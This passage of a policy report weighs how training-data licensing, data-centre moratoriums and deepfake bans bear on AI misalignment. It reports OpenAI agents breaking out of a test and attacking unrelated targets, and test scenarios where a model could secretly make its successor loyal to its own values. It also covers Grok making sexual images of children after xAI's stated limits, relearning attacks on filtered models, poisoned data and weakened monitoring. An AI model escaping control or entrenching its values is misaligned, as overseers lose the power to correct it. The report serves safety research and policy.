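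They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. When the filtered models judged possible answers to weapons-related questions one at a time, they did about as well as random guessing. They showed no loss of general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the weapons knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards.

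These attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could run longer ones. O'Brien and colleagues think finding enough good text would be harder. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attack that used both extra training and text supplied in the prompt.

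Filtering training data mainly helps with controlling a misaligned model, because it limits the damage the model could do but does not make it less likely to pursue the wrong goal. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so it helps if the model never learned the most dangerous knowledge. Earlier experiments that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model may need to understand in order to avoid.

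### What models learn from reading about AI

To study one such tendency, Tice and colleagues tested whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They trained four versions of the same model. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on that text with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

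They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model was designing its successor and could secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from different source material, to test whether what the models had learned carried over.

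| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AI worked much better than removing the discussion of AI, though it lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The benefit remained after the usual later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Developers may not need to restart pretraining, since adding the documents in its last 1% gave most of the benefit.

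The effect of bad examples is less clear. After the later training, the model that had read extra stories of AI behaving badly was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Perhaps it is easier to train a model out of behaviour that it already recognises. But *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found, in a small artificial test, that models that had seen more bad examples in pretraining were more likely to carry a fault later learned in one area over to others. The two results are compatible because the first concerns training meant to make a model safer, while the second concerns training that makes it worse.

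The models in both studies are far smaller than frontier systems. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task, and Tice and colleagues did not test the reinforcement learning that frontier developers now rely on. Extra documents about good behaviour also did not stop their models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful examples. Still, the experiment is good evidence that text about AI in a model's training data can affect how the model behaves, which gives outside researchers a strong reason to want to see that text.

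### Why a licence filter is not a safety filter

These experiments do not show that obeying copyright law makes a model safer. A licence filter selects text by its ownership and terms of use, not by its content as a safety filter does. Many research papers on viruses carry open licences and would pass a licence filter, while a gardening book would fail if its publisher refused permission.

The effect on text about AI is harder to predict. A strict licensing rule would remove many recent novels from training data, including both those with murderous computers and those with kind ones. It would keep openly licensed research papers, including some on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Some publishers would sell licences and others would not, and there is no reason to expect the sellers' books to be more reassuring about AI.

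The effect of training-data licensing on a model's alignment is unknown, but somebody could test it fairly cheaply. The Common Pile team has released models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and Tice and colleagues have released their scenarios. Running those models on the scenarios and comparing them with models trained without that restriction would give a rough answer, although the models would differ in more than the licensing of their training data.

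The shared record-keeping is a more plausible benefit, but probably a small one. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, about 60% of popular datasets in the most widely used public repositories have wrong or missing licence information. A licensing duty would therefore force developers to do a lot of checking. A developer that can trace each document to its source can also investigate strange model behaviour more easily. But the filter in *Deep Ignorance* needed no licence records, and frontier developers already filter for safety to some extent. Outsiders also can't use a company's better records unless the company shares them.

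Licensing could even hinder research. Each experiment used 550 billion tokens, about a quarter of what Common Corpus offers, so researchers could train models on this much openly licensed text. But they could not use Common Corpus to find out how ordinary web text affects a model, because it leaves out most of the blogs and forums where people discuss AI.

### What disclosure laws reveal

Copyright concerns have also led legislators to require more openness. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template for the required summary of training content, providers must describe their main sources and list the largest websites they crawled, in most cases the top 10% by amount of content. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

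California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data on their websites. They must disclose the sources, the rough number of data points, any cleaning or filtering, and whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic text. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how legislators weakened the bill. After industry groups objected that it would expose trade secrets, legislators changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and exact numbers to ranges.

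The results have been disappointing. OpenAI posted a short statement saying that it uses public data, data from partners, users and staff, and synthetic data. Google posted an equally brief statement covering all its generative AI services and acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it gets and processes data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets and violates free speech.

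Shen and colleagues point out that AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under a general law on unfair competition, which is less than the minimum copyright damages for four books. A developer that trained on pirated books may decide it is cheaper to be vague about its training data. The law was partly meant to help authors, but the threat of their lawsuits gives developers a strong reason not to comply fully.

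Even honest summaries would not answer most of the questions that alignment researchers ask. Shen and colleagues distinguish between documents about the data, searches for a particular item, access to samples, and access to everything. Applied to alignment research, their approach gives roughly this result:

| Question | What researchers need | Is a public summary enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on synthetic text? | A general description | Yes |
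| Did a safety test leak into training? | Searches for particular passages | No |
| Where did a behaviour come from? | The relevant text, and often a way to train models on it | No |
| Has someone poisoned the data? | A search of all the data | No |

Samples are not much use for finding poisoned data. If 250 malicious documents are hidden among 500 million, a random sample of 500,000 has only a 22% chance of containing any of them. A sample of 5 million has a 92% chance, but researchers would still have to recognise two or three bad documents among millions of ordinary ones.

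Searching for an exact phrase will miss paraphrases and translations, so a developer could honestly report that a test was not in its training data when a reworded copy was. Researchers cannot determine whether a model trained on a text by questioning the model, because it can fail to repeat text it trained on and can sometimes produce a passage word for word without having trained on it.

Small changes could still make public summaries more useful. For example, California could require developers to name the models that wrote their synthetic text. The risk of subliminal learning depends largely on which model was used, and readers can't tell that from a statement that a company uses "synthetic data." Naming the models would reveal little that a competitor could exploit.

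### Public summaries or secure access

A drafter who wants copyright rules to help alignment researchers has to choose between giving the public limited information about training data and giving a few people detailed access to it. Public summaries are easy to produce, and journalists, authors and competitors can all check them for mistakes. But companies will resist adding detail that exposes trade secrets or invites lawsuits, and publishing a complete dataset could be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release the documents they had filtered out because these would have given others a ready-made collection of weapons-related biology.

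With secure access, approved researchers could search a developer's data on the developer's own computers or at a trusted institution, without taking copies away. American courts have already let copyright plaintiffs inspect OpenAI's training data, so companies can arrange this when they have to. Alignment researchers have no comparable right. Someone would also have to choose the researchers and pay for supervision, and other scientists could not easily check a result if they were not allowed to see the data.

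The hardest question for the drafter is whether authors may use what the researchers find. If they may, developers will fight the law or hand over as little as possible. But a ban could let a company use a safety programme to keep evidence of piracy out of court. One compromise would be to forbid researchers to pass on what they learn about particular works, but still let authors demand the same evidence from the company through the courts. Authors would be no worse off than they are now, and developers would have less reason to hide data from people who only want to study the model.

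The law should let researchers run experiments as well as read the data, because tracing a behaviour to its source often means training a model with some of the text left out. These experiments need not be a heavy burden on developers. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip. A developer with 100,000 of these chips could provide that much computing by using all of them for 12 minutes.

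## Energy caps and data centre moratoriums: effects on pace, safety work and verification

Frontier developers can't train a model without chips and electricity, though they can find substitutes for much of the text they lose. Most supporters of limits on data centres want lower power bills, cleaner air or less noise, and some also want to slow AI down.

### Four kinds of limit

People use the phrase "data centre restrictions" for several measures, which leave developers with different ways to keep growing:

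| Measure | What it limits | What developers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cap | The electricity a site or region may use | Replace old chips with more efficient ones |
| Construction moratorium | New data centres, and sometimes upgrades | Run existing sites at full capacity and build elsewhere |
| Cost-sharing rule | Nothing directly, but operators pay for the grid upgrades they need | Build as before at a higher cost |
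| Chip limit | The manufacture, sale or use of AI chips | Improve algorithms and use chips the rule doesn't reach |

An energy cap slows the growth of computing power without stopping it. Epoch AI has estimated that the amount of computation leading AI chips can do per unit of electricity rises by about 40% a year. A site with a fixed power supply could therefore increase its computing power by up to about 40% a year if its operator kept replacing the chips.

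Cost-sharing rules protect households but should hardly affect the pace of AI development. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre and its chips cost $50 billion and last five years, which comes to $10 billion a year. Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour adds about $530 million a year, so a rule that doubled the electricity bill would raise the total by only 5%.

### What S. 4214 would do

The main federal proposal in the United States is S. 4214, Senator Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* of March 2026. Unlike most measures against present harms, it is partly a response to the risk of human extinction. Its opening findings quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out".

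The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, including work already under way. A site counts as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also counts, whatever its purpose, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment for dense computing (liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts for a single rack of servers). An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, so 20 megawatts could run about 14,000 of them.

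A developer couldn't escape the rule simply by building many 19-megawatt sites, because the "at scale" test has no minimum size and connected sites under the same owner count as one. But the bill doesn't define "at scale", so courts or regulators would have to decide how small a site could be and still be covered. It doesn't define "upgrading" either, so it's unclear whether an operator could replace a broken chip with a newer model. The 20-megawatt test could also cover a scientific supercomputer that has never been used to train a chatbot, and the bill has no exemption for safety research.

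To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly end it and ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, partly to check that they do not threaten "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them
- new data centres don't raise household bills or harm the environment, take no subsidies, create union jobs and go ahead only if local communities approve

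The approval requirement matters most for misalignment, because it would let the government stop a release. But it covers only products, so it would not apply to systems that a company is still testing. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test in July, before anyone had asked to release them, so the requirement would not have prevented the escape.

The moratorium also doesn't set up an approval system, though it gives the industry a reason to accept one. The more companies need new data centres, the stronger that reason is. Tying approval to job protection and union labour makes the package harder to pass. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of its conditions.

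Two other parts of the bill may matter as much as the freeze. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre and could inspect the sites. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the export ban would be nearly total.

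### Which moratoriums are in force

S. 4214 has not become law. On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, urged Congress to pass it (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, could veto it.

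New York has the first statewide data centre moratorium in the US. Governor Kathy Hochul's July order pauses environmental permits for new hyperscale (very large) data centres (Law360, *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order*) for up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected development at $10 billion. That is small by the industry's standards, about 1% of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend.

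A pause in Texas would matter much more, because a quarter of the planned American AI build-out is there, according to a CNN report cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised to stop new approvals until the state legislature passes protections for residents. Other states may follow, since voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres in November.

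### How much a freeze would delay AI

Computing power multiplies from year to year, so the delay depends on the logarithms of the growth rates. Suppose a rule lasts T months. Let gₙ be the number of times compute normally multiplies in a year, and gᵣ the number under the rule. Then

delay = T × (1 − ln gᵣ / ln gₙ)

The fraction is the share of T that developers would normally have needed to reach the same amount of compute, and the rest of T is the delay.

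Suppose hardware normally triples each year but grows only 1.7 times during a one-year freeze. Since ln 1.7 / ln 3 is about 0.48, the delay is 12 × (1 − 0.48), or about 6 months.

But developers also find better algorithms, which let them get the same performance from less hardware. "Effective compute" is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms triple in efficiency each year regardless of the freeze, effective compute grows by a factor of 9 normally and 5.1 under the rule, and the delay falls to about 3 months.

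Epoch AI's published estimates give a similar result. In January 2026 it estimated that the world's total AI computing power was growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Its 2024 study of language models found that algorithms improved roughly threefold a year, with a plausible range of about 1.8 to 5.3. With these figures, the same freeze delays hardware by 6.7 months and effective compute by 3.5 months. Across the plausible range for algorithms, the delay to effective compute is between 2.8 and 4.5 months.

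An American freeze might produce a figure close to the 1.7 in this example. Suppose the United States accounts for 75% of the world's new AI compute, the rough share used earlier for copyright. If American construction stopped and the rest of the world continued as before, total compute would grow by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 3.3. The table applies the formula to this and other one-year cases, assuming algorithms still improve threefold.

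| What happens for one year | Hardware growth | Hardware delay | Delay in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country stops adding AI compute | 1.0× | 12 months | 6.2 months |
| Every country freezes power use but replaces its chips | 1.4× | 8.6 months | 4.5 months |
| The United States stops and nothing moves abroad | 1.6× | 7.4 months | 3.9 months |
| The United States stops and half the construction moves abroad | 2.4× | 3.0 months | 1.6 months |
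| Texas stops and nothing moves elsewhere | 2.9× | 1.4 months | 0.7 months |

These are calculations, and nobody has yet measured how a moratorium affects frontier development. They also treat the world's compute as one pool, so a developer with all its chips in the United States would lose more time than the table shows, and one based in China might lose none.

The measures' effects may also come at different times. S. 4214 would stop half-built sites immediately, but New York's order and the Texas proposal apply to new permits or approvals. A site that needs a permit today might not have opened for two years anyway, so a one-year pause could have almost no effect until 2028.

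### Building elsewhere and catching up later

Developers can easily avoid a state moratorium. If they moved 80% of their blocked Texas projects to other states within the year, the delay in effective compute would fall from about three weeks to four days. According to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026), the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says its members will keep building, and Trump has offered to work with states that want the projects. Some companies may not need a new building, as Bickerton mentions reports that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has considered turning existing Texas warehouses into data centres.

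Moving abroad takes longer, but a national freeze would give companies a strong reason to do it. The freeze would also quickly change who has the most compute. If the United States held 75% of the world's AI compute and stopped adding to it, while the other 25% kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, the rest of the world would overtake it within twelve months. Anthropic calls the democracies' present lead in compute "substantial" and argues that they should not squander it. Some of the foreign growth would be in allied countries, but a freeze would still reduce American regulators' influence over frontier systems.

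The export clause in S. 4214 is meant to stop chip companies from selling hardware abroad that was meant for US sites, for example by sending chips intended for Texas to the Persian Gulf. If the clause worked, growth would slow in most other countries too, and the delay could approach the 6.2 months in the table's first row. But Chinese companies would still have the chips they make themselves, and smuggling would become more profitable.

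However, the clause would leave American chip makers with almost nowhere to send their products. They could cut production, which would prolong the delay, or buyers could store the chips until the freeze ended. This stockpile would be a form of compute overhang, or computing power that developers could suddenly put to use.

Suppose American data centre construction stops for a year, none of it moves abroad, and developers then install stored chips fast enough to return to the old trend within six months. The world's AI hardware would grow 3.8-fold in those six months, compared with 1.8-fold in a normal half-year. The freeze would cause no lasting delay, and safety testers would have less time to study each new generation of models than they would have had without it.

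Companies are unlikely to catch up completely after a freeze, because they won't keep buying chips indefinitely if they can't install them, and they also need transformers and electricians to build. But they could spend the freeze preparing sites and power supplies, which would add to a surge in construction when it ends. Lawmakers could reduce that surge by letting construction resume in stages, with a yearly limit on new capacity. S. 4214 has no such limit, so construction could resume everywhere at once.

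### Whether algorithms would slow down too

The calculation assumes that algorithms improve just as fast when chips are scarce. Researchers who think a moratorium would be more effective reply that new algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and other research rather than the final training of released models.

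If the American freeze also slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year, the delay in effective compute would rise from 3.9 to 6.0 months. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to hardware growth, the delay would be 7.4 months, the same as the hardware delay. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how closely algorithmic progress follows hardware growth, which nobody has measured well.

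Developers can improve AI systems with very little compute by writing better software around a model, giving it clearer instructions or checking its answers automatically. In early tests, written instructions for particular kinds of work raised agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points. A moratorium would hardly slow this kind of progress. But some of these methods use more compute when people run them. A model that solves a task half the time will solve it at least once in two independent attempts 75% of the time, but two attempts use twice the compute.

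AI's growing role in AI research makes the estimate more uncertain. If it raised algorithmic progress to tenfold a year, the American freeze would delay effective compute by only 2.5 months. But AI systems that do research need chips to run, so a shortage could slow their research in particular.

### What the extra time is for

A delay of a few months is worth having only if people use it well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress and explains how to use the time. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that progress has been much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. The second is that the July break-out by OpenAI's agents showed that a group of agents would attack targets unrelated to their task. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable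 group with the same faults could take control of computers across the internet.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are much more useful to study, which partly answers the worry that alignment research can't advance until more capable systems exist. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

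At 3.9 months of delay for each year of freeze, an American construction freeze would have to last about three years to produce one year of delay and about six to produce two, even if nothing moved abroad. Developers would also be free to use the extra time however they liked.

Amodei's plan links the time more directly to safety work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives in a jurisdiction. In Amodei's version, training continues, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. First, evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

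*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Altman had already told a podcast in July that "we may have to pace" AI development, after the break-out led OpenAI to pause its own training, as Axios reported. But Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it proposed to slow. Anthropic's lead doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to have a regulator set the pace.

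In November Anthropic specified that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. The waiting periods would then total 12 weeks. At 90 days each, they would total about a year and a half, which is within the range Amodei says would help.

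Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that even this would be enough. Lifland thinks safe superintelligence needs many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would need an agreement. Amodei responds to the objection about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and supports the three bills Amodei recommends to do this, including AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

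A data centre freeze could provide a useful part of the time needed for alignment if Amodei is right about how long that will take. If Lifland is right instead, an American freeze would help mainly by persuading China that the United States is serious.

### Whether safety research would lose compute

A freeze gives safety researchers more time before a given level of capability arrives, but it could also leave them with fewer chips. Which effect matters more depends on how developers divide their chips between safety research and other work.

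If a developer starts a year-long freeze with compute running at 1 unit a year, and that rate grows by a factor of 1.6 during the freeze, it can use 1.27 units over the year. Without the freeze, it would have reached the same effective compute after about eight months, having used 1.04 units. If safety research always gets 5% of the compute, the freeze gives it about 21% more compute and almost four more months of work before models reach that level. But if managers cut the share below 4.1%, safety researchers get less compute than they would have had without the freeze.

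So a fairly small cut would cancel the benefit in compute. Managers would have a reason to make that cut, because when chips are scarce, each chip used for an experiment could be used to serve a paying customer instead.

Little public data exists on the share of compute that AI companies give to safety work. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superintelligence alignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured so far, spread over four years. Fortune reported in 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, that the team never received this compute and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but this is not a figure for compute. OpenAI's broken promise shows that safety teams can lose out even while the supply of chips is growing fast, but this one case doesn't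 show what a moratorium would do.

A shortage of compute could also weaken monitoring, because developers use AI models to check what other models are doing. If a monitor uses a tenth as much compute as the agent it watches, a developer short of chips could run about 10% more agents by switching the monitors off. The developer could also save compute by checking only a sample of the agents' work, or by using a smaller monitor that misses more.

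Outside researchers usually rent chips, so a shortage would raise the price they pay. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took 20,000 H100-hours, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour. If a freeze doubled the price, a university with a fixed grant could train half as many models, while a frontier developer with its own data centres would pay nothing extra for the chips it already had.

Legislators could protect safety research by reserving some public compute for alignment researchers, or by requiring developers to keep giving safety research the same share of their compute during a freeze. Legislators would first have to define safety research, since developers could give that label to any work that makes a product more reliable. Requiring developers only to publish the share would be easier and would show whether a freeze reduces it.

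### What energy reports and inspections can verify

Any agreement to limit large training runs needs a way to check that companies are keeping to it. Electricity data could help, because a site can't do more computing than its power supply allows.

Suppose a report shows that a data centre used an average of 100 megawatts over a 90-day quarter. That is enough to run about 71,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, around 40% of its maximum, together they can do about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in the quarter. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The site could have trained such a model in about six weeks, while a site using 5 megawatts could not have done so in the whole quarter.

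The reports under S. 4214 would include each site's energy use, emissions and heat output. Heat output is a useful check on the electricity figures, because almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. An operator with its own gas turbines could omit their power from those figures, but it would have trouble hiding the warm water and the exhaust.

But an electricity total can't tell an inspector:

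- whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions
- how much computing they did, unless the inspector also knows what kind of chips they are
- whether the site was one of several working on the same model
- whether the model was safe

More detailed power readings would help a little in telling training from serving customers. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips compute and pause at the same time, which can make power use swing sharply, while customers' requests produce a more irregular pattern. But an operator can smooth out the swings with batteries or dummy calculations. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognise because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers.

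Inspectors could fill some of these gaps by counting the chips and examining how they are connected. S. 4214 would also let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, demand written answers and make future permits depend on compliance. But these powers cover only the moratorium and the required reports on matters such as water, noise, wages and subsidies. The bill doesn't require operators to report how many chips a site has, who rents them or what they are running. Operators could easily add the number and type of chips to their reports, since they already have that information. Information about customers and training runs is more sensitive, so operators would have to give it to the government in confidence.

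Better algorithms would gradually make site inspections less useful. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every such policy may reach a point where the training run is too small to police. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a model that needs 71,000 chips today will need about 8,000 in two years. Those chips would draw 11 megawatts, well under the bill's 20-megawatt threshold.

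Site inspections would work better alongside the evaluators Amodei wants inside each company. An evaluator can see how a company trains a model and whether it follows its safety commitments, but may not know about a secret data centre. An inspector with electricity records is more likely to find it.

### Limiting chips instead of buildings

A moratorium on data centre construction still lets developers train new models in existing data centres and run the models they already have. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once developers have trained a dangerous system, limits on training matter less and governments need to control inference, the running of finished models.

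Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues for targeting the chips themselves. Krueger and 26 other researchers have proposed a "hardwired" pause, in which factories would switch from making chips that can train models to making "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. These would replace existing AI chips. People could keep using today's AI, but anyone who stole or smuggled the new chips could not use them to build more advanced AI.

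This would slow development far more than a freeze on data centre construction, and it would work wherever a company built its data centres. It could also improve control, because a regulator could withdraw a model in practice if chips ran only approved models. Enforcement would start with very few companies. *AI breakout time* notes that a single company makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips, at about $400 million each, and sales of these machines are much easier to trace than sales of individual chips.

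The plan also has to deal with the chips people already own. Krueger's group estimates that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of them. But if the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the remaining 0.1% would be 20,000. Together they could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. Someone would have to gather or link them without being noticed, which would be difficult for a criminal group but less so for a government.

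Engineers would also have to design a lock that could withstand attacks by a state with its own chip laboratories. Replacing the world's AI chips would take years, and the existing chips could go on training models until then unless governments restricted them too. The lock might not have to be perfect, though, because a government that had to break it on thousands of chips one by one would lose time, and other countries might notice.

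Others object to the pause itself. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and everyone would lose the benefits. Krueger answers that the plan doesn't depend on trusting China, since a secret programme would need either hidden chips or a hidden chip industry. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises the concern that many forms of international restraint concentrate power. For example, with inference-only chips, whoever approved the models would decide which AI the whole world could use.

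Alignment researchers could study an approved model's answers on an inference-only chip, but they couldn't retrain the model to see what changes its behaviour. The experiments on filtered data and on stories about well-behaved AI would both have been impossible with only these chips. Governments could keep some ordinary chips for alignment research in supervised laboratories. Training one model for such experiments takes about 20,000 chip-hours, so a laboratory with 1,000 chips could train one about every 20 hours. But it would have to run continuously for almost eight years to reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

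## Deepfake bans: which designs reach the developers of frontier systems

A deepfake ban covers one kind of output, unlike a data centre moratorium, which affects everyone who needs new chips for any purpose. Most deepfake bans bind people who have no say in how a company builds a frontier system. A ban's effect on misalignment therefore depends mainly on who has to comply.

| Who must comply | Law in force | What they must do | Maximum penalty |
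|---|---|---|---|
| People who make or share the images | US Take It Down Act (since May 2025); UK sexual offences law | Not publish intimate fakes of real people without consent; in the UK, not make them either | Two years in prison for publishing (US) or sharing (UK) images of adults |
| Platforms that host the images | Take It Down Act (since May 2026); UK Online Safety Act | Remove reported images within 48 hours (US); find and reduce illegal content (UK) | $53,088 per violation (US); £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (UK) |
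| Makers of "nudify" apps | EU AI Act, as amended (since 2 December 2026) | Not offer the app in the EU | €35 million or 7% of annual turnover |
| Developers of general AI tools | EU AI Act, as amended (since 2 December 2026) | Build in safeguards and correct misuse | €35 million or 7% of annual turnover |

### Bans on users and platforms

The criminal part of the Take It Down Act applies to anyone who knowingly publishes a real or synthetic intimate image without consent, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The duties on platforms began on 19 May 2026, a year after the criminal part took effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) enforces these duties. Platforms must give people a way to request removal and delete known identical copies as well as the reported image.

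A platform that ignored 1,000 valid removal requests could owe $53 million at the rate given in Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). But the removal duty covers only services where users post content, so it doesn't apply to a company that sells an image generator and hosts nothing.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 outlaws sharing intimate deepfakes without consent and requires platforms to manage the risk of illegal content. Miotti and Wasil (2024) criticised it in *Combatting deepfakes* for placing no duties on the developers of AI models. Since February 2026, creating an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has also been an offence in England and Wales. In September the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned platforms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against intimate deepfakes.

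Laws that punish people for posting deepfakes or require platforms to remove them may help victims a lot, but they barely affect frontier developers. Sending someone to prison for posting a fake doesn't change the model that made it. Alignment researchers keep the same data, models and compute, and nobody gains the power to correct or withdraw a frontier system. Oversight hardly improves either, because a removal request identifies where the image is but usually not which tool produced it. The laws also don't change the pace of AI development. These conclusions rest on reasoning rather than measurement, but it is hard to see how a takedown rule could affect a company that hosts no content.

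The exception is a company that owns both a platform and a frontier model.

### The Grok case

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Users generated at least 23,000 sexual images of children this way, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

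Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January over Grok's sexual deepfakes. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X first responded by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. That warning put the responsibility on users. Later in January xAI announced limits on sexual images of real people, but in February Reuters found that Grok still made them, even when told that the subject had not consented. In June Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

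In July the British MP Jess Asato sued xAI over fake sexual images of her. InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026) reports that her lawyers call the case the first to apply privacy law directly to an AI developer. Asato is asking the court to make xAI adopt effective and permanent technical measures. If she wins, one victim's lawsuit will have forced a frontier developer to change its system without any new law.

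Ofcom's investigation moved into its decision phase in October. By then X had blocked pornography for users who had not verified their age, and Ofcom had disclosed new restrictions on Grok, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December. So regulators have obtained some changes, but slowly. Ofcom took about nine months to reach the point of deciding whether X had broken the law, while platforms in the United States have 48 hours to remove an image.

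Most of this scandal was not misalignment, because Grok did what users asked and its developer had chosen to allow a good deal of it. Asato's lawyers found that Grok's internal instructions forbade helping with crime but set no limits on fictional adult content with dark or violent themes. Vergnolle thinks that xAI removed the safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value.

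If xAI meant its January limits to work, however, then by February Grok was behaving in a way its developer did not intend. xAI could not or did not stop it, even though the company ran the model on its own computers, could change it at any time, and was under investigation. This is a discouraging example for anyone who expects a developer to correct a more dangerous fault quickly.

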